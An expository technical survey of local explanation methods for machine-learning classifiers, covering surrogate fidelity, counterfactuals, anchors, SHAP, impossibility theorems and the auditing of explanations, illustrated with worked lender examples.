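Some classifiers label an input by comparing it with stored examples. Such a classifier might refuse an applicant because the most similar past applicant was refused. This explanation describes the procedure correctly but doesn't locate the decision boundary. Including the nearest approved applicant in the explanation gives some information about the boundary. If the nearest refused applicant is 1 unit away and the nearest approved one is 3 units away, any change to the input smaller than 1 unit leaves the refused applicant closer, so the label stays the same.

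Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, are harder to explain in this way because many similarities contribute to each label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. An image matches the "royal beak" prototype with a similarity of 8 and the "emperor neck patch" with 3. The totals are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin, so the image is labelled royal. An explanation that lists only the strongest match would be "royal beak, 8". A second image has the same beak score but stronger matches to the two emperor prototypes. Its totals are 115 for royal and 137 for emperor, so it is labelled emperor but gets the same explanation.

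Soria and colleagues add prototypes to an explanation until it guarantees the label. In the penguin example, two are enough. If the beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and no other prototype scores above 3, the royal total is at least 14 points higher than the emperor total, so the label cannot change.

Real networks needed many more prototypes, on average 25 for a network that identifies cars, 41 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 239 for one that identifies birds. These explanations often show ten prototypes, and only the network for handwritten digits needed fewer than that. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations are misleading. That is too strong if a reader takes an explanation only as a list of the largest similarities, because that list is correct. The guarantee also covers combinations of similarities that perhaps no image could produce, so fewer prototypes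 might be enough for real images. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks.

### The conclusion that survives

An explanation depends on the decision boundary if it describes how changes to the input would affect the label, but not if it describes the score or the computation. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs information about the boundary, while a programmer can find out why the software stopped at a blank field without it.

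The amount of information needed depends on the claim. Stating that A would be refused with savings of 2.99 requires knowing the label of only one other input. Calling that input the nearest refusal also requires knowing that no refused input is closer. An abductive explanation requires knowing that a whole slice of the input space contains no boundary, but not where the boundary lies elsewhere.

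A surrogate for the whole classifier makes a much larger claim. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow decision tree can support it. They fix a collection of simple tests and measure a tree's error by how often it disagrees with the classifier on a given distribution of inputs. If the collection is not too rich (it has finite VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of these is true:

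- For some distribution, no tree built from the tests can get the error as low as one likes.
- Trees can always reach any desired accuracy, but no limit on their depth in terms of accuracy works for every distribution.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

There is no intermediate case in which the necessary depth must grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

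A tree that tests single features needs a depth of only two for the first lender's rule. The second lender requires income plus twice savings to be at least 12, which gives a sloping boundary that such tests can only approximate in steps. Suppose applicants come in pairs, one just on each side of the boundary. A tree with few leaves puts most pairs in the same leaf and misclassifies one member of each of those pairs. With enough pairs, placed close enough together, a tree of any fixed depth will make such errors. If no applicant is within some fixed distance of the boundary, a limited number of steps separates everyone correctly. If the tests can use income plus twice savings directly, one test is enough.

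How much of the boundary a surrogate must reproduce therefore depends on where the inputs lie and which tests its readers can understand. Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but their theory does not give the number of queries or the computing time needed to find one.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods. The query counts come from different problems, so they indicate scale and do not rank the methods.

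| Method | Part of the boundary needed | How it is obtained | Access and queries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | All of it, implied by the model's form | Read | The model; no queries | Correct, but too long to follow |
| Extracted tree | All of it, where sampled inputs fall | Sampled | Labels; tens of thousands for a 31-node tree | Wrong labels in small or rare regions |
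| Exact tree reconstruction | All of it | Searched | Exact nearest counterfactuals; about 74–148 for forests with five features | None in the labels, but the cost can grow exponentially |
| LIME | None in particular; it fits scores | Sampled | Scores; 5,000 by default for tables | Blends distant regions, or reflects the score's steepness |
| Local Surrogate, ABLE | One or more nearby pieces | Searched, then sampled | Labels or gradients; at least 450 evaluations for the fastest ABLE variant | Presents one piece, or a blend, as the whole |
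| Boundary-based gradients | The slope at or near the closest point | Searched | Gradients; several attacks per input | Misses other pieces and joint changes |
| Counterfactual | A point across the boundary, ideally the nearest | Searched | Labels or gradients; about 600 to five million labels for A with Growing Spheres | Not the nearest, or silent about other features |
| Anchor | A box that the boundary mostly avoids | Sampled | Labels; depends on the number of candidate rules | Small regions of exceptions |
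| Abductive explanation | A slice that the boundary never crosses | Proved from the model | The full model; solver calls instead of queries | Correct, but often lists too many features |

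## How fidelity is measured and why the region matters

Anyone who can query a classifier can test a surrogate's fidelity by submitting the same inputs to both models and comparing the outputs. The result depends on how they compare the outputs and, often more, on which inputs they choose.

### The main measures

Label agreement is the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the classifier give the same label. The surrogate "always refuse", for example, matches the first lender on 58 percent of the square. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) also measures agreement separately for each of the classifier's labels. By that measure, "always refuse" agrees with the lender on all of its refusals and none of its approvals.

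Squared disagreement compares scores instead of labels. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it as

D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where f is the classifier's probability, g is the surrogate's, and X is a random input from a chosen distribution. A perfect match gives 0. Shrestha and colleagues report the square root, which is on the same scale as the probabilities.

D can also be interpreted using the Brier score from forecasting, which is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If events occurred with the classifier's probabilities, D would be the average amount by which the surrogate's Brier score exceeded the classifier's. This interpretation assumes the classifier is correct, so a surrogate with a D of 0 reproduces all the classifier's mistakes.

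R² compares D with how much the classifier's score varies:

R² = 1 − D / Var(f(X)).

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. One that always predicts the classifier's average score has an R² of 0, and a surrogate that does worse than that has a negative R².

The same surrogate can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a surrogate for the gentle version of the lender's software (k = 0.1) outputs 0.49 for everyone. Because the lender's scores run only from 0.40 to 0.65, D is about 0.0035, which looks excellent. But R² is about 0, and since 0.49 means refusal, the surrogate refuses everyone and label agreement is 58 percent.

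Some explanations assign a value to each feature but include no surrogate model that makes predictions, so their fidelity needs other tests. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) measure the fidelity of Shapley values for networks that detect faults in power systems and predict buildings' energy use. They add the Shapley values to the average score, compare the total with the network's output, and report nearly perfect results. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that methods whose values add up to the score by construction pass such a test trivially. Swapping the values of two features would make the explanation wrong, but the total, and therefore the measured fidelity, would stay the same.

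Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey also describe, tests the individual values in an explanation. It subtracts a random change from the input, uses the explanation to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error. For applicant A, with an income of 9 and savings of 3.5, a linear fit to the labels in a disc of radius 1 gave savings a weight of 0.55. If A's savings fall by 0.4, the predicted fall in the output is 0.22, but the lender still approves, so the squared error is 0.05. If they fall by 0.6, the predicted fall is 0.33, but the label drops from 1 to 0, so the squared error is 0.45. Infidelity therefore depends heavily on the size of the changes.

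### Overall error is an average over regions

Suppose the test inputs fall into separate regions A₁, A₂ and so on, and μ(A) is the share of inputs in region A. Then

D = μ(A₁) · D₁ + μ(A₂) · D₂ + …,

where D₁ is the disagreement within the first region. Label agreement averages in the same way. A region that contains few test inputs therefore has little effect on the total, however badly the surrogate does there.

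Suppose 95 percent of inputs are far from the boundary, and a copy agrees with the classifier on all of them but on only 60 percent of the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 98 percent. If the copy guessed at random near the boundary, overall agreement would still be 97.5 percent. Yet people near the boundary are the ones whose decisions a small change could alter.

A small error in a threshold has the same effect. A copy of the first lender's rule that requires savings of 2.8 instead of 3 agrees with the lender on 98.8 percent of the square. But it approves everyone whose income is high enough and whose savings are between 2.8 and 3, and the lender refuses all of them.

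### Burger's test at the boundary

Burger measured this effect on the half-moons data, using a small neural network as the classifier. The 50 explanation targets were points where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, practically on the boundary. Burger drew 3,000 inputs from a normal distribution around each target, fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels and tested it on 4,500 new inputs from the same distribution.

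Burger also calculated each surrogate's Target-Model Skill, which compares it with a simpler reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the classifier, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. If r always gives the classifier's average score over the test inputs, skill equals R². Burger's reference was almost the same, since for each target it always gave the network's average probability over the 3,000 inputs used for fitting.

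| Distance from target | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

Disagreement was 0.109 among inputs within 0.3 of a target, about twice the overall figure of 0.054. Across targets, the difference averaged 0.056, with a 95 percent interval of 0.042 to 0.069. Inputs this close to a target made up only 4.3 percent of the total and contributed about 0.005 to the overall disagreement, so even a perfect match there would have lowered it only to 0.049. At the targets, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogates were wrong by 0.19 on average. Fitting them to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

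Skill probably fell partly because probabilities near the boundary are closer to 0.5, which makes the reference, a constant forecast, less wrong there and harder to beat. The surrogates also had the difficult task of describing most of the dataset with one straight boundary each, because the bell curve had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while the two crescents together are only about 3 units wide and 1.5 high.

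A smaller sampling region might therefore have given better results near the targets. Poyiadzi and colleagues explained one prediction of another network trained on half-moons data, using spheres of different sizes. Agreement generally rose as the sphere shrank, and the weight on one feature changed from positive to negative. Burger's experiment is good evidence that an average can hide a large local error, but it doesn't show that linear surrogates always fail near a boundary.

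Burger recommends reporting fidelity both across the neighbourhood and near the target, using inputs that were not used for fitting. Testing competing methods on the same inputs is also important, but the comparison of ABLE with LIME did not do this.

### Inputs that could not exist

Burger also checked whether the altered inputs were possible, using 250 people from the Adult census data and five features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding independent Gaussian noise to these features produced physically impossible people in 72.9 percent of samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did so in 73.2 percent.

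Most of the impossible samples had negative capital gains or losses, although both are zero or more in the data. For the many people with 0 for both, noise centred on 0 makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in about three-quarters of samples. Preserving correlations does not help, because a bell curve around 0 still extends below it. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar people avoided the problem.

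Noise that preserves the correlations between features helps avoid unusual combinations of individually possible values. In data on breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise gave unusual combinations in 66 percent of samples, compared with 12 percent for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7 percent.

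The 73 percent figure does not apply to LIME's own sampling. When Burger tested LIME on six census features, excluding capital gains and losses, only 0.2 percent of its samples were physically impossible. However, a check based on distance to real records flagged 36 percent of the samples as unusual, compared with 10 percent of real records not used to build the check.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that when features depend on each other, perturbation methods can query a model where it had little or no training data. Training does little to determine the boundary there. Suppose the first lender trains a network on its past decisions, and no past applicant had an income below 2 and savings above 8. The network might approve people in that corner by accident. If samples are spread evenly, 4 percent fall in the corner,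 so a surrogate gains 4 percentage points of label agreement by approving it too. A reader would then conclude that high savings can make up for a low income, although no real applicant would benefit.

Unrealistic inputs can still be informative. In the earlier example of car ownership, only an invented applicant could show whether the classifier used the car or the savings. Samples should resemble real cases if the explanation is about what happens to real applicants, but may need to include unrealistic ones if it is about which features the classifier depends on. Sarpong and Commey note that a dishonest developer can exploit the difference between sampled inputs and real cases to make explanations misleading.

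A second model can generate more realistic samples. For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent replacements, because LIME's usual method of removing words often leaves ungrammatical sentences. LIME-LLM's AUROC was 34 to 135 percent higher than LIME's, depending on the task. But the second model can be wrong, so it needs checking too.

### How the boundary's shape affects stability

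Explanations are less faithful and less stable where the decision boundary bends sharply. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is wavy, a gradient explanation can rank cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. If the boundary is smoother, their explanations are more alike.

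Hill and colleagues estimate how far an explanation is likely to differ from others nearby. Their method works as follows:

1. Find many points on the boundary and estimate the distance d between each pair, measured along the boundary.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, e^(−λd), where λ is a constant.
3. To compare two inputs, average these similarities, giving more weight to boundary points close to each input.
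4. Feed the results into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from the values at similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.

The values here are the feature weights from an existing method, such as KernelSHAP. High uncertainty means that the explanations of nearby inputs do not reliably predict the explanation of this input.

Applicant C, with an income of 6 and savings of 5, is equally close to the boundary points (4, 5) and (6, 3). These points are 2.8 apart in a straight line but 4 apart along the L-shaped boundary. With λ = 1, their similarity is 0.018, compared with 0.059 if a straight boundary connected them. Hill and colleagues prove more generally that if a boundary consists of flat pieces, bending one of them lowers the similarity of any two inputs.

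The method was tested by simplifying classifiers and checking whether the estimated uncertainty fell. For boosted trees, a stronger penalty on the number of leaves reduced the uncertainty from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data and from 2.67 to 0.25 on German credit data. Smoothing a network trained on CIFAR-10 images reduced it only from 0.033 to 0.032. Estimates that cover only random sampling error mostly changed little on the tabular data.

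These tests show that the uncertainty follows the complexity of the boundary, as designed, but they are weaker evidence that it identifies misleading explanations. The method also assumes that explanations change smoothly. For applicant D, a change of 0.02 in income or savings switched the nearest counterfactual from one feature to the other. The method would treat applicants this similar as nearly the same case, so at best it could mark the area as uncertain without showing where the switch happens.

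Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a neural network learns from adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it), can make the network's decision boundary flatter. They also found that the boundary was more curved next to adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images. Methods that look for the nearest part of the boundary may therefore find an unusually curved one. This matters because the largest curvature determines the worst-case change in an explanation (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, 2026).

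### Why explanation methods disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate study of 24 data scientists, participants in 86 percent of responses either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

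One measure Krishna and colleagues propose is feature agreement, the share of top-k features that two explanations have in common. Tabular LIME ranked income first for A, while Local Surrogate gave all the weight to savings, so their feature agreement is 0 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1, but only because there are just two features.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) traces much of this disagreement to the choice of region. It shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the classifier, but over different sets of inputs. Some methods match the classifier's scores, and others match the slope of its score surface. The table lists six of the eight methods.

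| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on small changes | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Scores |
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
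| Integrated gradients | Scaled-down copies of the input | Slopes |

Two methods can disagree even when both are correct, because they can measure the effects of different changes. The second lender's score is income plus twice savings. The gradient measures the effect of a small change. For A, it is 1 for income and 2 for savings, so savings matter more per unit. Occlusion measures the effect of setting a feature to zero. This lowers A's score by 9 for income and by 7 for savings, so occlusion ranks income first.

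Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is accurate in every region unless the classifier is as simple as the surrogate. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the permitted kind can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one region, its worst error in some other region is at least d. For a linear fit to the first lender's labels, d is at least 0.25 in squared error, because a linear function is continuous and the label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

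The choice of test can determine which explanation method scores best. Han and colleagues used several methods to find the least important features for a network that predicts life expectancy, then altered those features and measured how little the prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

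Explanations can also disagree for reasons other than region. Two runs of LIME can differ by chance alone, and *GRANITE* (2026) shows that methods can disagree because they treat dependent features differently. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same assumptions about missing features, and then measuring the sampling error of each. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to reveal something about the classifier.

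Explanations can also agree and all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns in its study of flood detection from radar images. For A, tabular LIME and a linear fit to the whole square both rank income above savings, so both would give the wrong answer to someone who asked which requirement A was closer to failing.

### High fidelity without a useful explanation

Surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can also produce different explanations. In another experiment on census data, Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest and varied only how the samples combined features. The squared disagreement between surrogate and forest on nearby real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But shuffling the features changed which one had the largest weight in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8 percent,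 so chance explains some of these changes but probably not all.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reports a similar result. Patel replaced exact ages with age-group midpoints before passing them to a fixed random forest. The R² of LIME's surrogates barely changed, even where their weights changed. KernelSHAP was more sensitive than LIME. Depending on the grouping, 45 to 94 percent of people had a large change in the Shapley value for age without any change in their label, although the ranking of features stayed almost the same. A reader could not have detected these changes from a fidelity score.

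Fidelity is also easy to achieve in a small enough region. In the disc of radius 0.4 around A, the lender approves everyone, so the rule "always approve" has perfect label agreement, but A cannot learn from it what could lead to a refusal. Skill is undefined here because a constant reference also matches every label, so the formula would divide by zero.

Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that such explanations are very useful, and argue for considering coverage (the size of the region) alongside fidelity and simplicity. In the same disc, "approve if savings are at least 3" also has perfect fidelity and is nearly as simple. But it remains correct as the disc grows to a radius of 5, while "always approve" fails once the radius exceeds 0.5. A can learn which change to avoid only from the rule about savings.

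## What an explanation tells its recipient and whether it can be checked

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the classifier, but not how much its recipient learns. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is always correct but adds nothing. Günther and colleagues propose that an explanation should at least let the recipient rule out some behaviour of the classifier that the prediction alone left possible. A recipient who does not trust the provider also needs a way to check that the explanation is true.

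### Ruling out possible classifiers

The framework represents what the recipient already knows as a class F of classifiers that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees with up to three levels of tests. The recipient then learns the score f(x₀) of an input x₀, followed by an explanation of that score.

1. Keep every member of F that gives x₀ the same score as f does. This set is F_predict.
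2. Within that set, keep every classifier for which the same explanation would be correct. This set is F_explain.
3. Draw n other inputs at random, and compare the patterns of predictions that F_predict and F_explain can produce on them.

The explanation is informative for samples of size n if, with a probability above zero, F_explain can produce fewer patterns than F_predict.

Suppose applicant A, with an income of 9 and savings of 3.5, knows that the first lender has a minimum for income and another for savings, but not what they are. A's approval shows that the minimums are at most 9 and 3.5, but not whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 9 and savings of 3.2. If the lender then guarantees that A's nearest refusal is at savings just below 3, the explanation is informative because A can infer that the savings minimum is 3 and that the lender would approve that person.

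An explanation can rule out some classifiers without being informative. A decision tree's score is flat inside each leaf, so its gradient is almost always 0. If an applicant, A, learns that the gradient is 0, A can rule out trees that split at exactly A's income or savings. But for any such tree and any finite sample of other applicants, a tree with a slightly different split makes the same predictions for A and the sample, so A has learned nothing about those predictions.

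How much a recipient learns from an explanation depends on what they already know. If they know that the score is linear, they can determine it completely from its gradient and its value at one point. They learn nothing from the gradient if they already know the weights too.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

The table gives the main theorems of Günther and colleagues for numerical features with a continuous distribution. In the middle column, the explanation does not rule out any pattern of predictions, whatever the sample size.

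| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable scores, even with limited slopes; polynomials of any degree | Scores whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
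| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Arbitrary counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable scores | Trees of limited depth; scores with limited slopes, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable scores |

The gradient of a score f at an input x₀ does not rule out the predictions that any other differentiable score g makes on a finite sample of other inputs, provided g agrees with f at x₀. Some ball around x₀ is small enough to contain none of the sample. We can construct a function that equals f in the inner part of this ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth transition in between. This function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's predictions on the whole sample.

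This construction fails if the gradient can change only gradually. Suppose an applicant at x₀ scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5, and the gradient there has length 0.02. If the gradient changes by at most 0.01 per unit of distance, the score at a distance r is at least 0.62 − 0.02r − 0.005r². This stays above 0.5 up to r = 3.2, so the lender approves everyone within that distance of the applicant. Limiting only the gradient's length does not rule out the construction, because the gradient could still change abruptly next to x₀.

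**SHAP.** Suppose applicants cover the first lender's square evenly, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The lender approves 42 percent of all applicants, 70 percent of those with A's income and 60 percent of those with A's savings. A's SHAP values are therefore 0.34 for income and 0.24 for savings. These values depend only on the average output over all applicants and the outputs for applicants with an income of exactly 9 or savings of exactly 3.5. A random sample almost never includes such applicants. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give each sampled applicant any score, by putting them in a tiny leaf, and still produce the same SHAP values for A.

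The same is true of additive models built from such trees, because a curve of unlimited complexity can take any value at the sampled points without changing at A's point. This holds even though a SHAP value for an additive model is exactly the height of that feature's curve at the input, minus the curve's average.

Strong relationships between features can also make SHAP uninformative, even when the scores are simple. Günther and colleagues consider data in which two features are always equal, with scores that are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero. SHAP values here also depend on the scores of inputs where the two features differ. Such inputs never occur in the data, so changing their scores can produce the required SHAP values without affecting any real case.

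A deep tree can give any labels to a finite sample inside an anchor's box and still reach a precision of exactly 95 percent by choosing the labels in the rest of the box. An arbitrary counterfactual adds only one labelled point, which a rich class of classifiers can fit along with any labels on the sample.

A guaranteed nearest counterfactual is informative because every closer input must have the original label. A's nearest refusal is 0.5 away, so the lender approves everyone less than 0.5 from A, an area covering 0.8 percent of the square. Applicant B, at (9, 9), is five units from the nearest refusal, and B's guarantee covers 31 percent of the square. An anchor without exceptions similarly fixes the label throughout a box. Both guarantees hold however complex the classifier is.

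Heuristic searches and sampling cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct. Exact solvers and logical proofs can, but they generally need access to the full model. Even a proven explanation may apply to nobody except its recipient. For example, the abductive explanation "an income of 1 is enough for refusal" applies only to applicants whose income is exactly 1, so it is informative only if incomes are recorded in whole units or wide bands.

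### How tight the limits must be

A limit on depth helps because a tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves. Once fitting a sample takes all of them, none are left for fitting the explanation too. But the limit must be fairly low to be useful. A tree with 12 levels can have 4,096 leaves, enough to give separate leaves to A, an arbitrary counterfactual and any 4,094 other applicants. The counterfactual therefore rules out no pattern of scores on a sample of 4,094 or fewer other applicants.

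A limit on how fast scores can change makes a counterfactual informative, because inputs close enough to it must share its label. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0, and the counterfactual's score is −0.2. If scores change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the lender refuses everyone within two units of the counterfactual. If the provider doesn't report the score, the recipient can't rule out a score of −0.0001, in which case the refusals might extend only a thousandth of a unit.

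Such limits are still needed when the recipient has many explanations. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations of randomly chosen inputs, provided that any anchors do not overlap. Changing a classifier in an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to make it consistent with each explanation, so its predictions elsewhere can follow any pattern. The recipient learns the predictions for the explained inputs, but could have learned them without the explanations.

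For anchors and SHAP, these results are weaker than they sound, because the definition counts only patterns that an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose A learns that 95 percent of applicants who satisfy a rule get approved. If 20 of these applicants are drawn at random, the chance that the lender refuses all 20 is less than one in 10^26. The framework still counts this pattern as possible, because its proof chooses a tree after seeing who is in the sample. The lender's actual rule does not depend on who applies next, so A has learned a great deal. SHAP values also reveal the classifier's average output. A's values add up to 0.58, and subtracting this from A's output of 1 gives the lender's overall approval rate, 42 percent.

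Gradients and arbitrary counterfactuals provide no such statistical information about unrestricted classes, because the region where they hold can have arbitrarily small probability. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of the framework to future research.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study whether feature attributions can answer specific questions about a model, such as whether lowering a feature would change the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. A linear method explains the sum of two models by adding their explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For moderately rich model classes, such as neural networks, these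 methods can do no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

Models with opposite behaviour near an input can have the same attributions. Suppose a second lender approves applicants with an income of at least 4 and savings of at most 7. As with the first lender, 60 percent of applicants meet the income condition and 70 percent meet the savings condition, so A's SHAP values are again 0.34 and 0.24. But the first lender would reject A if A's savings fell by slightly more than 0.5, while the second would reject A only if they rose by more than 3.5. Anyone who uses the SHAP values to predict whether a fall in savings would hurt A must give the same answer for both lenders and will be wrong about one.

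Gradients can do better on questions about very small changes. This is consistent with the negative result of Günther and colleagues, because a gradient gives the slope at the input but not how far that slope continues. In experiments, the complete and linear methods often performed close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. A's question about savings can be answered with a single evaluation, by submitting an application with savings of 2.9.

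*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that a linear explanation should be expected to fail on a highly nonlinear model. It proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single features fail. Applicant E, at (1, 1), needs more of both income and savings to be approved, which a value for the pair can express but separate values cannot.

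### Checking explanations from pooled decisions

The explanations so far have been true, but a provider might invent them, for instance to make a hiring system look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether applicants could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. Their auditor sees n random inputs with their labels and explanations, but cannot submit new inputs.

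They describe a local explanation of x as a region R_x around x and a simple rule g_x that should match the classifier inside it. For an anchor, the region is a box and the rule gives the same label everywhere. For a gradient, the region is implicitly a small ball and the rule is linear. SHAP values have no clear region, so this kind of check does not apply to them. The framework uses these measures:

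- **Local loss** is the share of inputs in R_x for which g_x and the classifier give different labels. For an anchor, this is 1 minus the precision.
- **Explainability loss**, L_γ, is the share of all inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- **Locality**, λ, is the smallest share of the data distribution that any of the regions covers.

Explainability loss can distinguish cases with the same average local loss. Suppose 10 percent of explanations are each wrong on half of their region and the rest are perfect. The average local loss is 5 percent, the same as if every explanation were wrong on 5 percent of its region. With γ = 0.1, the explainability loss is 10 percent in the first case and 0 in the second.

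To estimate it, the auditor can split the inputs into two groups and use the second group to test the explanations given to the first. This works if enough inputs from the second group fall inside each region. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of inputs needed is at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold γ and ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share. If λ, γ and both tolerances are 0.1, this is about 100,000. If λ is 0.001, it is about 10 million.

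Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that no auditor can avoid the dependence on λ. For every auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, there are a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of inputs is at most

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger tolerance, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditor cannot avoid the bound by combining weak evidence from many regions with only a few inputs each, because the proof constructs classifiers for which seeing fewer than about 1/ε inputs in a region gives no information about which of them the provider is using.

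### A region with nobody in it

Suppose a lender uses 20 features, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and applicants are spread evenly across them. The lender tells an applicant in the middle of every scale that the nearest refusal is five units away. The lender is therefore claiming to approve everyone within five units of that applicant, a ball that touches every side of the 20-dimensional cube of possible applicants. The ball contains only about one applicant in 41 million, so an auditor with a million decisions has a 2.4 percent chance of finding even one inside it. With two features, the ball would be a disc covering 79 percent of the square, and about 785,000 of the auditor's decisions would fall inside it.

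If the lender's guarantee is true, it is informative by Günther and colleagues' definition, because the ball has a positive probability. In practice, the applicant learns about almost no one else from it, and the pooled decisions can almost never be used to test it.

The provider cannot always make explanations easier to audit by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule in a ball that covers more than 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features, is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in that ball. With 20 features, this threshold is about one input in 1.2 billion. For regions covering that share of the data and tolerances of 0.01, their proof implies that an audit may need more than 84,000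 inputs. For regions at the 30-feature threshold, it may need more than two billion.

Anchors can do better because their regions can remain large when they restrict only a few features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors are useful and auditable on tables with few features. They are more pessimistic about images because an explanation that highlights particular pixels usually applies to very few other natural images. Image anchors also define their regions by pasting parts of one image onto others, which produces unrealistic images.

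### When every explanation is different

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) studies a related check that compares inputs with matching explanations. Consistency is the chance that another input given the same explanation has the same label. Sufficiency is the chance that another input to which the explanation applies has the same label, even if it received a different explanation. If the first lender explains every approval with "income at least 4" and never uses it to explain refusals, the explanation's consistency is 100 percent. Its sufficiency is 70 percent, because the lender refuses 30 percent of applicants with an income that high. For anchors, sufficiency equals average precision.

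Estimating these measures requires the same explanations to recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample size roughly proportional to the number of distinct explanations is enough for a given accuracy. In one experiment, they used each decision tree as its own explanation, so the true consistency was 1. Very few records were enough for an accurate estimate with a 64-leaf tree, but with a 2,048-leaf tree it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9.

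Checking can be impossible if no explanation ever recurs. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give the same explanations on every finite sample, although one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other scores 0.5 on both. In practice, a method that highlights every word of a film review has a true consistency of 1, but its estimated consistency was 0 because no two reviews had the same words.

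Rounding SHAP values can raise their estimated consistency. In theory, their consistency is perfect, because they determine the score once the baseline is known. On census data, the estimate was 0.02 with exact values and 0.95 after rounding to one digit, but on chess data it stayed at 0 after the same rounding. The results also depend on the population. In two groups of the census data with different shares of high earners, anchors were the most consistent method in one group and SHAP in the other.

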